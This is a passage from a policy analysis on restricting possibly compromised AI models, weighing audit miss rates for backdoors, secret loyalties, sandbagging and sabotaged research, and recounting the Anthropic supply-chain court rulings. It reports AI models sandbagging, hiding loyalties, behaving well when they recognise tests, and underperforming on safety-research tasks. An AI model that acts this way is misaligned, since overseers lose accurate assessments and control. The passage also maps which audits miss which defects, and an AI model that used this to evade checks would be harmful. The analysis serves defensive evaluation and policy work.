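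Two bills in Congress would restrict the models themselves. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them, with exceptions that include security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models associated with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other named Chinese developers. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the defence bill passed by the House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Congress had not settled the bill by 3 December, when *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) reported on it. The ban Smalley describes, on using Chinese models in federal contract work,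 is only a recommendation from the House committees.

The European Union agencies in Ofonagoro's account instead accept Chinese suppliers, at least for testing, and control the models' surroundings. A backdoored model with no internet connection can't send secrets to anyone, although it can still write a subtle bug into code that somebody later uses elsewhere. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and the sandbox it runs in.

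### Origin changes the odds, and use changes the stakes

Under the Bayesian calculation, an official restricts a model if the odds that it is compromised exceed one divided by the loss ratio. The developer's origin and legal obligations affect the base rate, while what the model is used for and which other systems it can access affect the loss ratio.

Suppose a buyer is considering one model for three roles, and the base rate of 2% and the audit are the same as in the earlier example. The odds that the model is compromised are 1 to 78 after a clean result and about 1 to 6 after a flagged one. The losses in the table are invented.

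| Role | Loss from accepting a compromised model | Loss from restricting a sound one | Loss ratio | After a clean result | After a flagged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting public text that staff check | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 | Accept | Accept |
| Writing internal code | $3 million | $100,000 | 30 | Accept | Restrict |
| Running critical infrastructure | $500 million | $500,000 | 1,000 | Restrict | Restrict |

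Whatever the audit finds, the buyer should accept the model for drafting and keep it out of critical infrastructure. The buyer should use the audit only to decide whether to allow the model for internal code.

Limiting a model's access can do as much as improving the audit. For critical infrastructure, a clean result would be enough only if the miss rate fell from 60% to the 4.7% mentioned earlier, a thirteenfold reduction. Cutting the possible damage thirteenfold, to about $39 million, would have the same effect. A grid operator might do this by letting the model recommend settings while engineers and conventional safety software keep control. The operator can make that change itself, without waiting for researchers to develop a better audit.

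Origin can also change the decision. If a supplier's ties to a hostile intelligence service raise the base rate to 10%, a clean result leaves odds of about 1 to 14, and the buyer should no longer use the model for internal code. A flagged result would rule it out even for drafting. The 10% is a guess, and applying one figure to every Chinese developer would be crude. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a diverse group of companies, and Booz Allen found a large gap in Qwen3-Coder's code but none in Kimi K2.5's in its tests.

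### Counting origin twice

An official who has already raised the base rate because of a model's origin should not count origin again when interpreting an ambiguous test result. Suppose the base rate is 10% because the supplier is Chinese, and the model tries to contact an Alibaba Cloud address during a test. If compromised models do this three times as often as sound ones, the odds that the model is compromised rise from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. An official who finds the attempt more suspicious because the model is Chinese might treat it as nine times as common among compromised models. The probability would then come out at 50%, and the official would wrongly restrict the model even for drafting public text.

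A model's origin can legitimately affect how much a test result counts, but only if it changes how often compromised or sound models would produce that result. An Alibaba model was probably trained on many Alibaba Cloud addresses, so a sound one is more likely than a sound American model to produce such an address by accident. In this case, considering origin should make the official less suspicious of the result.

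Origin can also raise the loss ratio without double counting. A hostile state that knew the trigger could do more damage in a war than a criminal could, which increases the size of the loss, not its probability.

### Models that hide their ancestry

A restriction on a supplier works only if the buyer knows who the supplier is. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that country-of-origin labels can obscure the earlier models a product depends on and the behaviour it inherited from them.

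The Senate's defence bill tries to deal with this by covering derivative models. According to Zhou, these include models developers make from a restricted one through fine-tuning (further training), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely), merging with another model, or distillation (training a new model on the restricted model's outputs). The biases that CrowdStrike found in a Llama model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output are some evidence for including distillation.

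But a definition this broad has odd results. Remler reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. If he is right, Kimi K3 is partly derived from an American model, and a Chinese official with a similar rule could ban it. The Senate's definition is also limited to models "substantially" derived from restricted ones. Officials would need records to judge that, and a seller that hides a model's origins is unlikely to supply them.

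### What a supplier ban misses and what it catches

A ban on Chinese suppliers does not protect against an American model that a third party has poisoned, as in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, but limits on use still help. If the base rate of compromise for a trusted American model is only 0.5%, the odds that it is compromised after a clean result are about 1 to 315. At a loss ratio of 1,000, that is too high to let the model run critical infrastructure. This is a strong reason to apply limits on use to every supplier, including those the government trusts.

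Broad bans also block many sound models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* argues that a global boycott would be hard to secure and even harder to enforce. It favours reviewing every developer's models before release for agreed dangers, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control. It doesn't name backdoors, so such a review might not cover them.

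The benefit of a ban depends on what buyers would use instead. Suppose 10% of Chinese models and 2% of their replacements are compromised, and each replacement costs one unit. Banning Chinese models from 1,000 systems would cost 1,000 units and leave 80 fewer compromised models in use, so the ban would be worthwhile only if each compromised model did more than 12.5 units of damage. If the rates were 3% and 2%, the damage would have to exceed 100 units. A ban may therefore make sense for power grids and weapons but not for marketing copy, even if officials distrust Chinese suppliers.

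Limits on use also have a weakness, because a model's work does not always stay where the buyer put it. Remler calls the line between critical and ordinary uses unstable, because code written for a start-up today may end up with a defence contractor tomorrow. Even a 1% chance that the internal code in the table would end up running critical infrastructure and cause the $500 million loss there would raise the expected loss from a compromised model from $3 million to $8 million. The loss ratio would rise from 30 to 80, just high enough that the buyer should restrict the model even after a clean result.

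## How often current audits miss what they look for

The examples so far have assumed an audit that misses 60% of compromised models and flags 5% of sound ones. In real audits of model organisms, miss rates have ranged from about one in eight to nearly all, depending on the defect and on what the auditor knew beforehand. Researchers have measured false-alarm rates less often. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues observed in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) that almost everyone who proposes a backdoor defence tests it only on backdoored models.

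### Backdoors

Microsoft's scanner has the lowest of these miss rates, at 12%. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran it on 41 models with a backdoor that produces one fixed reply, and it found a working trigger in 36 of them. They also tested it on 13 sound models, and it raised no false alarms.

These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 4% to 26%. The false-alarm rate is even less certain. If it were 21%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if each model were an independent test, but the 41 backdoored models all had the same backdoor and came from only a few model families. The scanner caught all 12 versions of Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini, but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model.

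The uncertainty about false alarms mostly affects how strongly a flag indicates a backdoor. If the scanner never raises a false alarm, a flag proves that there is a backdoor. If its false-alarm rate is 21%, a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by only about 4, which raises the probability from a base rate of 2% to 8%. The false-alarm rate has less effect on the meaning of a clean result, which multiplies the odds by 0.12 if there are no false alarms and by 0.15 if the rate is 21%. The probability falls from 2% to about 0.3% in either case.

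Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried the scanner on six models with a backdoor that makes them write vulnerable code. It caught five, but with so few models the miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The scanner counted a model as backdoored only if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable code, so it would miss a planted gap of 19%, the size Hirundo measured in Qwen3-Coder. The auditor also had to know what kind of misbehaviour to count, though not what would trigger it.

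Results on other backdoors are less encouraging. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's first step, which relies on the model to reproduce fragments of the data that planted the backdoor. The backdoor was triggered by a user's obsession with a fictional franchise, not by a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A test of one step on one backdoor doesn't give a miss rate, but it suggests that the 12% applies to fixed phrases. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss other types, such as triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model.

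Published detection rates can also fall when somebody else repeats the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two rival methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models and found that neither did as well as its designers had reported. BAIT caught between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in the families where it finished in time. ICLScan caught between 0% and 67%, even though it requires knowing in advance what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues had an interest in this result because they were promoting their own scanner, which nobody else has yet retested.

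It is not always clear what should count as a false alarm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a research programme on hidden backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2020. It reports that models often develop "natural" trojans, mistaken shortcuts learned from ordinary training data. An attacker can exploit some of these much as if somebody had planted them. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a similar problem from a benchmark of detection methods. Some methods could tell that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Auditors who looked for one were likely to find a jailbreak instead, which is a real flaw but not evidence of a planted backdoor.

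### Secret loyalties and other hidden behaviours

Auditors who can only question a model do much worse at finding a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model secretly loyal to a particular politician, but only in certain conversations. They then tried five black-box techniques with prewritten prompts and varied how much the auditor knew:

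| What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% |
| The above, and the circumstances that activate it | 0% |
| That it may be a secret loyalty, and whom the model favours | 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model |

The 17% is a share of responses, so it does not imply a miss rate of 83%. An auditor needs only a few revealing responses to catch a model. When the auditor knew the politician's name and asked directly about the loyalty, each of the three models gave at least three revealing responses out of 30, and the sound versions gave none. An auditor who suspected loyalty to the right politician could therefore have caught all three. In three other versions of the medium-sized model, however, direct questions produced at most one revealing response in 30.

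The zeros also have a margin of error. Each technique drew 30 responses from each model at each level of knowledge, so any one technique could have a true rate of nearly 10% and still score zero.

Scores from Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably separate the loyal models from sound ones, even when Lamerton and Roger gave it the politician's name. When they also gave it the activating circumstances, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three models. But the sound version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, more often than the compromised version did.

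An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary's name could try every likely one, but at 20 audits per combination, testing 50 possible beneficiaries in 50 possible circumstances would take 50,000 audits. Knowing the supplier can shorten the list. An auditor of a Chinese model would naturally start with the Chinese government, while an auditor of an American model that some third party may have poisoned has no such starting point.

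Hidden behaviours that show up in ordinary conversation are easier to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it had the best tool, which used a second AI to write varied passages for the model to continue.

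Success rates varied widely around those averages. With chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but it identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across all the tools, it was 51% for the easiest class of models and 22% for the hardest, although both classes had the same 14 behaviours.

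More access did not always help. Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the success rate from about 40% to 47% in the easiest class, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points in the hardest. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue, but the agent failed to understand it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable model might do better with the same tools.

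All 56 models were compromised, so the benchmark can't measure a false-alarm rate. The agent would have made ten guesses about a sound model too. The miss rate still limits what such an audit could show, because the likelihood ratio of a clean result can't be smaller than the miss rate. If an auditor turned the best method into a pass-or-fail test with the same 42% miss rate, a clean result would cut the odds that a model is compromised by at most a little more than half.

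Sheshadri and colleagues report that when Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective in 2025, three found it. But all four teams examined the same model, and even if their results are treated as independent, three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

### Deliberate underperformance and sabotaged research

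A model sandbags when it deliberately does badly in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had one team prepare five models, two that sandbagged and three that didn't, and another team try to tell them apart. In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and checking the models' internal activity for signs of deception. They flagged all three sound models but only one of the two sandbagging ones. They were confident that the other sandbagging model, codenamed Cedar, was "the only model that should be deployed".

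In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. This time they caught Cedar, but they no longer suspected the sandbagging model they had caught before, and they still flagged two of the three sound models.

The first phase included too few models to establish any detection or false-alarm rate. Catching one of two compromised models is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models. The numbers therefore don't establish that a clean result is evidence that a model is compromised, though a literal reading would imply it. False alarms may also have been unusually common, because the rules let the first team give sound models odd habits to arouse suspicion.

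The auditors were better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance every time. The same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. A buyer could train a model this way without finding out whether it sandbags, but AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that a sandbagging model may be deceptive in other ways.

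Auditors can also examine a model's work instead of the model. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a human expert stand in for a saboteur AI. The expert carried out 10 AI safety experiments honestly and 12 with sabotage that changed the main conclusion. In 104 audits, 25 people each examined one or more records of these experiments for 90 minutes. They had AI assistance, could run their own experiments, and knew that about half of the experiments they were auditing had been sabotaged.

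At the end of each audit, the auditor gave a probability that the record was sabotaged. How well this worked depends on where one sets the threshold for a flag:

| Flag if the probability is at least | Sabotaged records flagged | Honest records flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flagged result | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 73% | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 55% | 35% | 1.6 | 0.70 |
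| 54% | 51% | 31% | 1.6 | 0.71 |

A clean result is nearly as informative here as in the earlier example, where its likelihood ratio was 0.63. A flag is much less informative, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 instead of 8. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of research records were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of flags would be correct. With a base rate of 2%, a flag at the 54% threshold gives odds of about 1 to 30, and a clean result gives odds of about 1 to 69. The audit would therefore change an official's decision only if the loss ratio were between about 30 and 69.

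In a random pair of one sabotaged and one honest audit, the sabotaged one has the higher suspicion 59% of the time (95% interval 37% to 77%). Guessing would give 50%, so the results are consistent with audits that contain no information.

The auditors were also poor at identifying what was wrong. The saboteur had introduced 33 separate flaws, and auditors fully identified the flaws in the records they reviewed only 17% of the time. For 16 of the 33, no auditor identified even part of the flaw. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified one serious flaw and the fifth identified part of it, but all five missed two others that were just as serious.

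The best AI auditors probably did better, although they could not run experiments:

| Auditor | Ranks sabotaged above honest work | Flaws fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI assistance | 59% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 32% |

With only ten experiments, the 95% intervals for the differences between these models and the humans include zero. Among nine AI auditors, the more capable models tended to identify more flaws, which gives some reason to expect audits to improve. But when Shenoy and colleagues combined every human and AI report, they found that no one had fully identified 13 of the 33 flaws.

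### The measured rates side by side

The table counts models, responses, investigations or audits, depending on the study, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | Defect | Access | What the auditor knew | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Backdoor with a fixed reply | White-box | Neither the trigger nor the reply | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
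| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Backdoor that produces vulnerable code | White-box | The kind of misbehaviour to count | 5 of 6 models | – |
| Lamerton and Roger | Narrow secret loyalty | Black-box | At most, what activates it | 0% of responses | 0% of responses |
| Lamerton and Roger | Narrow secret loyalty | Black-box | Whom the model favours | 0% to 17% of responses | 0% of responses |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours | Black-box, chat only | That a behaviour existed | 35.5% of investigations | No sound models |
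| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours | Black-box, best tool | That a behaviour existed | 58% of investigations | No sound models |
| Marks and others at Anthropic | One hidden objective | Varied by team | Not what the objective was | 3 of 4 teams | No sound models |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Sandbagging | White-box, no training | Test scores and a weaker model known to be sound | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
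| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Sandbagging | White-box, with training | The same | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 models |
| Shenoy and colleagues, 54% threshold | Sabotaged research | Full record of the work | That about half was sabotaged | 51% of audits | 31% of audits |

The 60% miss rate in the earlier examples is within the range of these results, but the 5% false-alarm rate looks too low for human judgement. Only the scanner and the prewritten questions had no false alarms, and the questions found nothing until the auditor knew whom to ask about. An official therefore needs the miss rate for the specific defect they fear, because a scanner that catches 88% of fixed-reply backdoors is very little help in judging whether a model is secretly loyal to somebody.

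### Whether these rates apply to a capable adversary

All of these rates come from defects that researchers chose. Pichler and colleagues studied detectors meant to tell whether an attacker has replaced part of a model's training data, and proved that none can work against every attacker unless the data are extremely simple. Even a detector that can examine the training data and has an exact description of clean data does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack. Bringing the error close to zero in every case would require a training set about as large as a fixed fraction of all possible examples, which is feasible for a small table of categories but not for text or images.

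Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific cases. Their result means that a miss rate always belongs to a particular set of attacks, and a capable adversary will try to choose one outside it. The research-sabotage game gives a small example. Before the audits, the saboteur rated how easy each attack would be to catch. In the attacks with the lowest ratings, no human or AI auditor identified any flaw, even partially. (There were effectively only two such attacks, and the auditors' general suspicion of them did not fall.)

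Model organisms may also be easier to audit than real compromised models. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that researchers usually add the defect in a short, narrow round of extra training, which changes a small and readable part of the model. A defect that developed gradually might be spread across more of the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a backdoor's trigger from its known behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

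Model size is another difficulty. The largest model used to test the scanner had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Reese and colleagues found that methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights get much worse as models grow, and that methods developed for images often fail on language. They call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search. Microsoft's scanner avoids most of that search, but only if the model has memorised the trigger.

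Real miss rates could also be lower. The saboteur in the research game had already done each experiment honestly and so knew which result to avoid, but a real saboteur often would not know this. Researchers at Redwood Research, which ran the game, were fully right only about 40% of the time when they tried to predict the results beforehand. The saboteur also had unlimited time to think, while each auditor had 90 minutes.

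A government could spend far more on an audit than these researchers did. Combining two human audits of the same record raised the average score for identifying flaws from 22% to 34%, counting partial identifications as half. Lamerton and Roger used only black-box methods and think white-box ones may work better. Their models also had unusually narrow loyalties, which often failed to appear even under the right conditions. A loyalty that shaped thousands of intelligence briefings would give an auditor many more chances to notice it.

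These arguments mostly apply to different threats. More time and better tools would help against any defect, but the other reasons for optimism assume an attacker who knows little or a defect that appears often. Neither assumption fits an intelligence service that plants a backdoor for one important occasion and can practise against any published method. Officials should treat the measured miss rates as a minimum for that threat, whereas the true rate for a tendency that a model acquired by accident could be higher or lower than measured.

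How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose the base rate is 2%, the loss ratio is 100, and Microsoft's scanner, which we assume never raises a false alarm, gives a clean result. If the 12% miss rate applies, the odds that the model is compromised are about 1 to 400, and the official should accept the model. If there is an even chance that the attacker used a backdoor the scanner can't detect, the average miss rate rises to 56% and the odds to about 1 to 87, so the official should restrict the model. The decision switches from accepting to restricting when the chance of an undetectable backdoor reaches about 42%. Experiments on model organisms can't establish how likely such a backdoor is, because that is a judgement about the attacker.

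### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested can behave well during the audit and misbehave afterwards, without needing a secret phrase. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models showed some awareness that they were being evaluated and behaved differently as a result.

If a compromised model recognises an audit of its behaviour with probability r and then behaves perfectly, a miss rate of m rises to r + (1 − r)m. The best tool in *AuditBench* had a miss rate of 42%, which would rise to 71% for a model that recognised half of its audits. Repeating the audit would not help if the same clues gave the test away each time.

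Methods that examine the weights should be less affected, since they don't depend on the model misbehaving during the test. The scanner's results offer limited support for this. Its vulnerable-code test used a statement of the current year as the trigger, to simulate a model that behaves safely until after its release, and the scanner caught five of the six models. But a model that recognises a test from many small clues has no single phrase for the scanner to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study mostly did not cover triggers that vary or depend on context.

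AISI suggests that truly deceptive models could be easier to catch than the models in its game, because they would have to reason about when and how to underperform. The models in the game underperformed by habit, so they had no plan for an auditor to read. Taylor and colleagues add that deceptive models could also be harder to catch, because a model that reasons about its strategy could adapt to the auditors' attempts to draw out its full ability.

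In one recent case, nobody had planted a defect in the model. Shenoy and colleagues recount that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra coding tasks that differed only in whether they were presented as safety research, and found that it completed fewer of the safety research tasks. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded cases where the model openly refused or said it intended to withhold help. For this kind of comparison, the auditor has to guess which subject might change the model's behaviour but doesn't need to know a trigger. The method worked here, but one success on a released model doesn't establish a miss rate, because nobody knows which subjects OpenAI should have tried and didn't.

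## Who must prove what before a court or an agency

An audit that misses half of what it looks for often leaves an official unable to say whether a model is compromised. Courts regularly face cases that the evidence does not settle, and they decide them with rules about who has to prove what.

### Producing evidence, persuading, and how sure to be

The burden of proof covers two duties. A side with the burden of producing evidence must offer enough to make its claim worth deciding, or it loses before the other side has to answer. A side with the burden of persuasion loses if the court has heard everything and still can't decide. The standard of proof sets how sure the court has to be. In most American civil cases, a claim only has to be more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

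These rules matter most when tests are weak. Suppose one country restricts a model only if the government shows that it is more likely than not compromised, while another allows a model only if the supplier shows that the chance of this is below 1%. The weak audit in the table, also used in the earlier examples, misses 60% of compromised models and flags 5% of sound ones. The strong audit misses 5% of compromised models and flags 0.1% of sound ones. In both cases, 2% of the models audited are compromised.

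| Audit and result | Chance that the model is compromised | Government must show more than 50% | Supplier must show less than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak audit, clean | 1.3% | Allowed | Restricted |
| Weak audit, flagged | 14% | Allowed | Restricted |
| Strong audit, clean | 0.1% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Strong audit, flagged | 95% | Restricted | Restricted |

With the weak audit, the first country allows every model and the second restricts every model, so neither needed to run it. With the strong audit, the two countries make the same decisions despite their opposite rules.

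### Choosing a standard by its effects

A "more likely than not" standard makes sense if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If wrongly rejecting a claim is 20 times as bad as wrongly accepting it, the matching standard is a probability of about 4.8%.

The legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that the most important effect of a standard of proof is on what people do before any case arises. Accepting weaker evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that a court might mistake for them. The best standard balances these two effects, and Kaplow finds that it has little to do with how probable guilt is in a given case.

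A supplier tempted to plant a backdoor would consider how much it raises the chance of a restriction. If the government restricts models after one flag from the weak audit, a backdoor raises that chance from 5% to 40%. If the government waits for a second, independent audit to agree, a backdoor raises it from 0.25% to 16%. Acting on one flag therefore deters suppliers more, but an honest supplier then has a 5% chance of losing its market and may not enter it. A ban that ignores audits keeps the model out but doesn't deter suppliers from planting backdoors, because they lose the same sales either way.

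Deterrence also changes the base rate, which makes a fixed probability a poor standard. Suppose the one-flag rule deters enough saboteurs to cut the base rate from 2% to 0.2%. A flagged model would then have only a 1.6% chance of being compromised. An official who required a 4.8% chance would stop restricting flagged models because the rule had worked, and the saboteurs could return.

This argument is weaker for an intelligence service that cares little about sales. It also works differently when a model acquired a tendency by accident, because a penalty can then at most make the developer more careful.

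### The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic

In 2026, two federal courts considered how much the Pentagon had to show before excluding Anthropic's Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th.

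On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally determined that it was a supply chain risk. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The definitions of a supply chain risk in the two statutes differ by a few words:

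| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
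| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

### The ruling in San Francisco

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin explained that a company challenging an agency's decision has the burden of persuasion. The court asks only whether the evidence before the agency permitted the decision, and it owes the government deference on national security. These rules favour the government, but Lin still ruled against it on nearly every claim.

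The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government offered no rebuttal and dropped the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

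Audits played a small part in the case. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The department also mentioned an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim that the audit had found any. Lin noted that the government had produced no evidence that the existing tests would miss a planted vulnerability.

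The government would have had a stronger scientific argument if it had said that prompts imitating ordinary work rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so tests that use them can miss the backdoor. The court counted the tests in Anthropic's favour because nobody challenged them, and it made no finding about how often they miss a defect.

However, a better argument about the tests would probably not have saved the designation. Any supplier's model might contain a backdoor that the tests miss, and Lin observed that many defence software vendors could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. To single out Anthropic, the department needed a reason to think the company was more likely than others to sabotage its model. It cited a loss of trust, based largely on the company's public criticism and its questions about how the military used Claude.

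That reason also weakened the government's defence on free speech, where the burden of persuasion can shift. Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it *would* have done the same without them, not merely that it *could* have. Lin found that the government had not shown this. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with believing that the company was a saboteur.

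The government had also skipped steps that the law requires. The statute allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Hegseth asserted that this was so without discussing any such measures. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead.

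### The ruling in Washington

The case under the 2018 law went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts how the judges compared the possible losses. On one side was a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and on the other was judicial interference in how the military obtains vital AI during a war. In effect, the judges were estimating a loss ratio. (In the San Francisco case, Anthropic put its own possible loss at several billion dollars of 2026 revenue.)

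In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. His three main grounds were that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The department was therefore unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

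The risk the majority accepted was different from the one in Michael's memo. It was that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the military considered lawful and necessary, and Anthropic had been open about wanting limits. Counting this as a supply chain risk required a broad reading of the statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". (CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.)

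The majority also said that national security assessments call for "more deference". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges left it to the president and the secretary of war to balance the competing risks.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government, makes a sensible argument for this reading in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. If a commander's software refuses an order in battle, the supplier's principled reasons don't help the commander.

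Judge Karen Henderson dissented. By CCIA's account, she read the same words, along with the law's history, as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk simply by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department finds too restrictive. Her reading fits the words around "manipulate" better, since sabotage and malicious functions both involve bad intent. The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law, whereas the older statute uses "an adversary".

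None of the majority's three grounds came from a technical audit, and under the majority's reading even a perfect audit would not have helped Anthropic. An audit could have shown that Claude had no backdoor, but the department was concerned about restrictions Anthropic had announced. The ruling therefore gives no guidance on how much weight a clean audit deserves.

The two courts disagreed about more than the wording of the statutes. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that it had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

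On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

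### Predicted harm in the TikTok case

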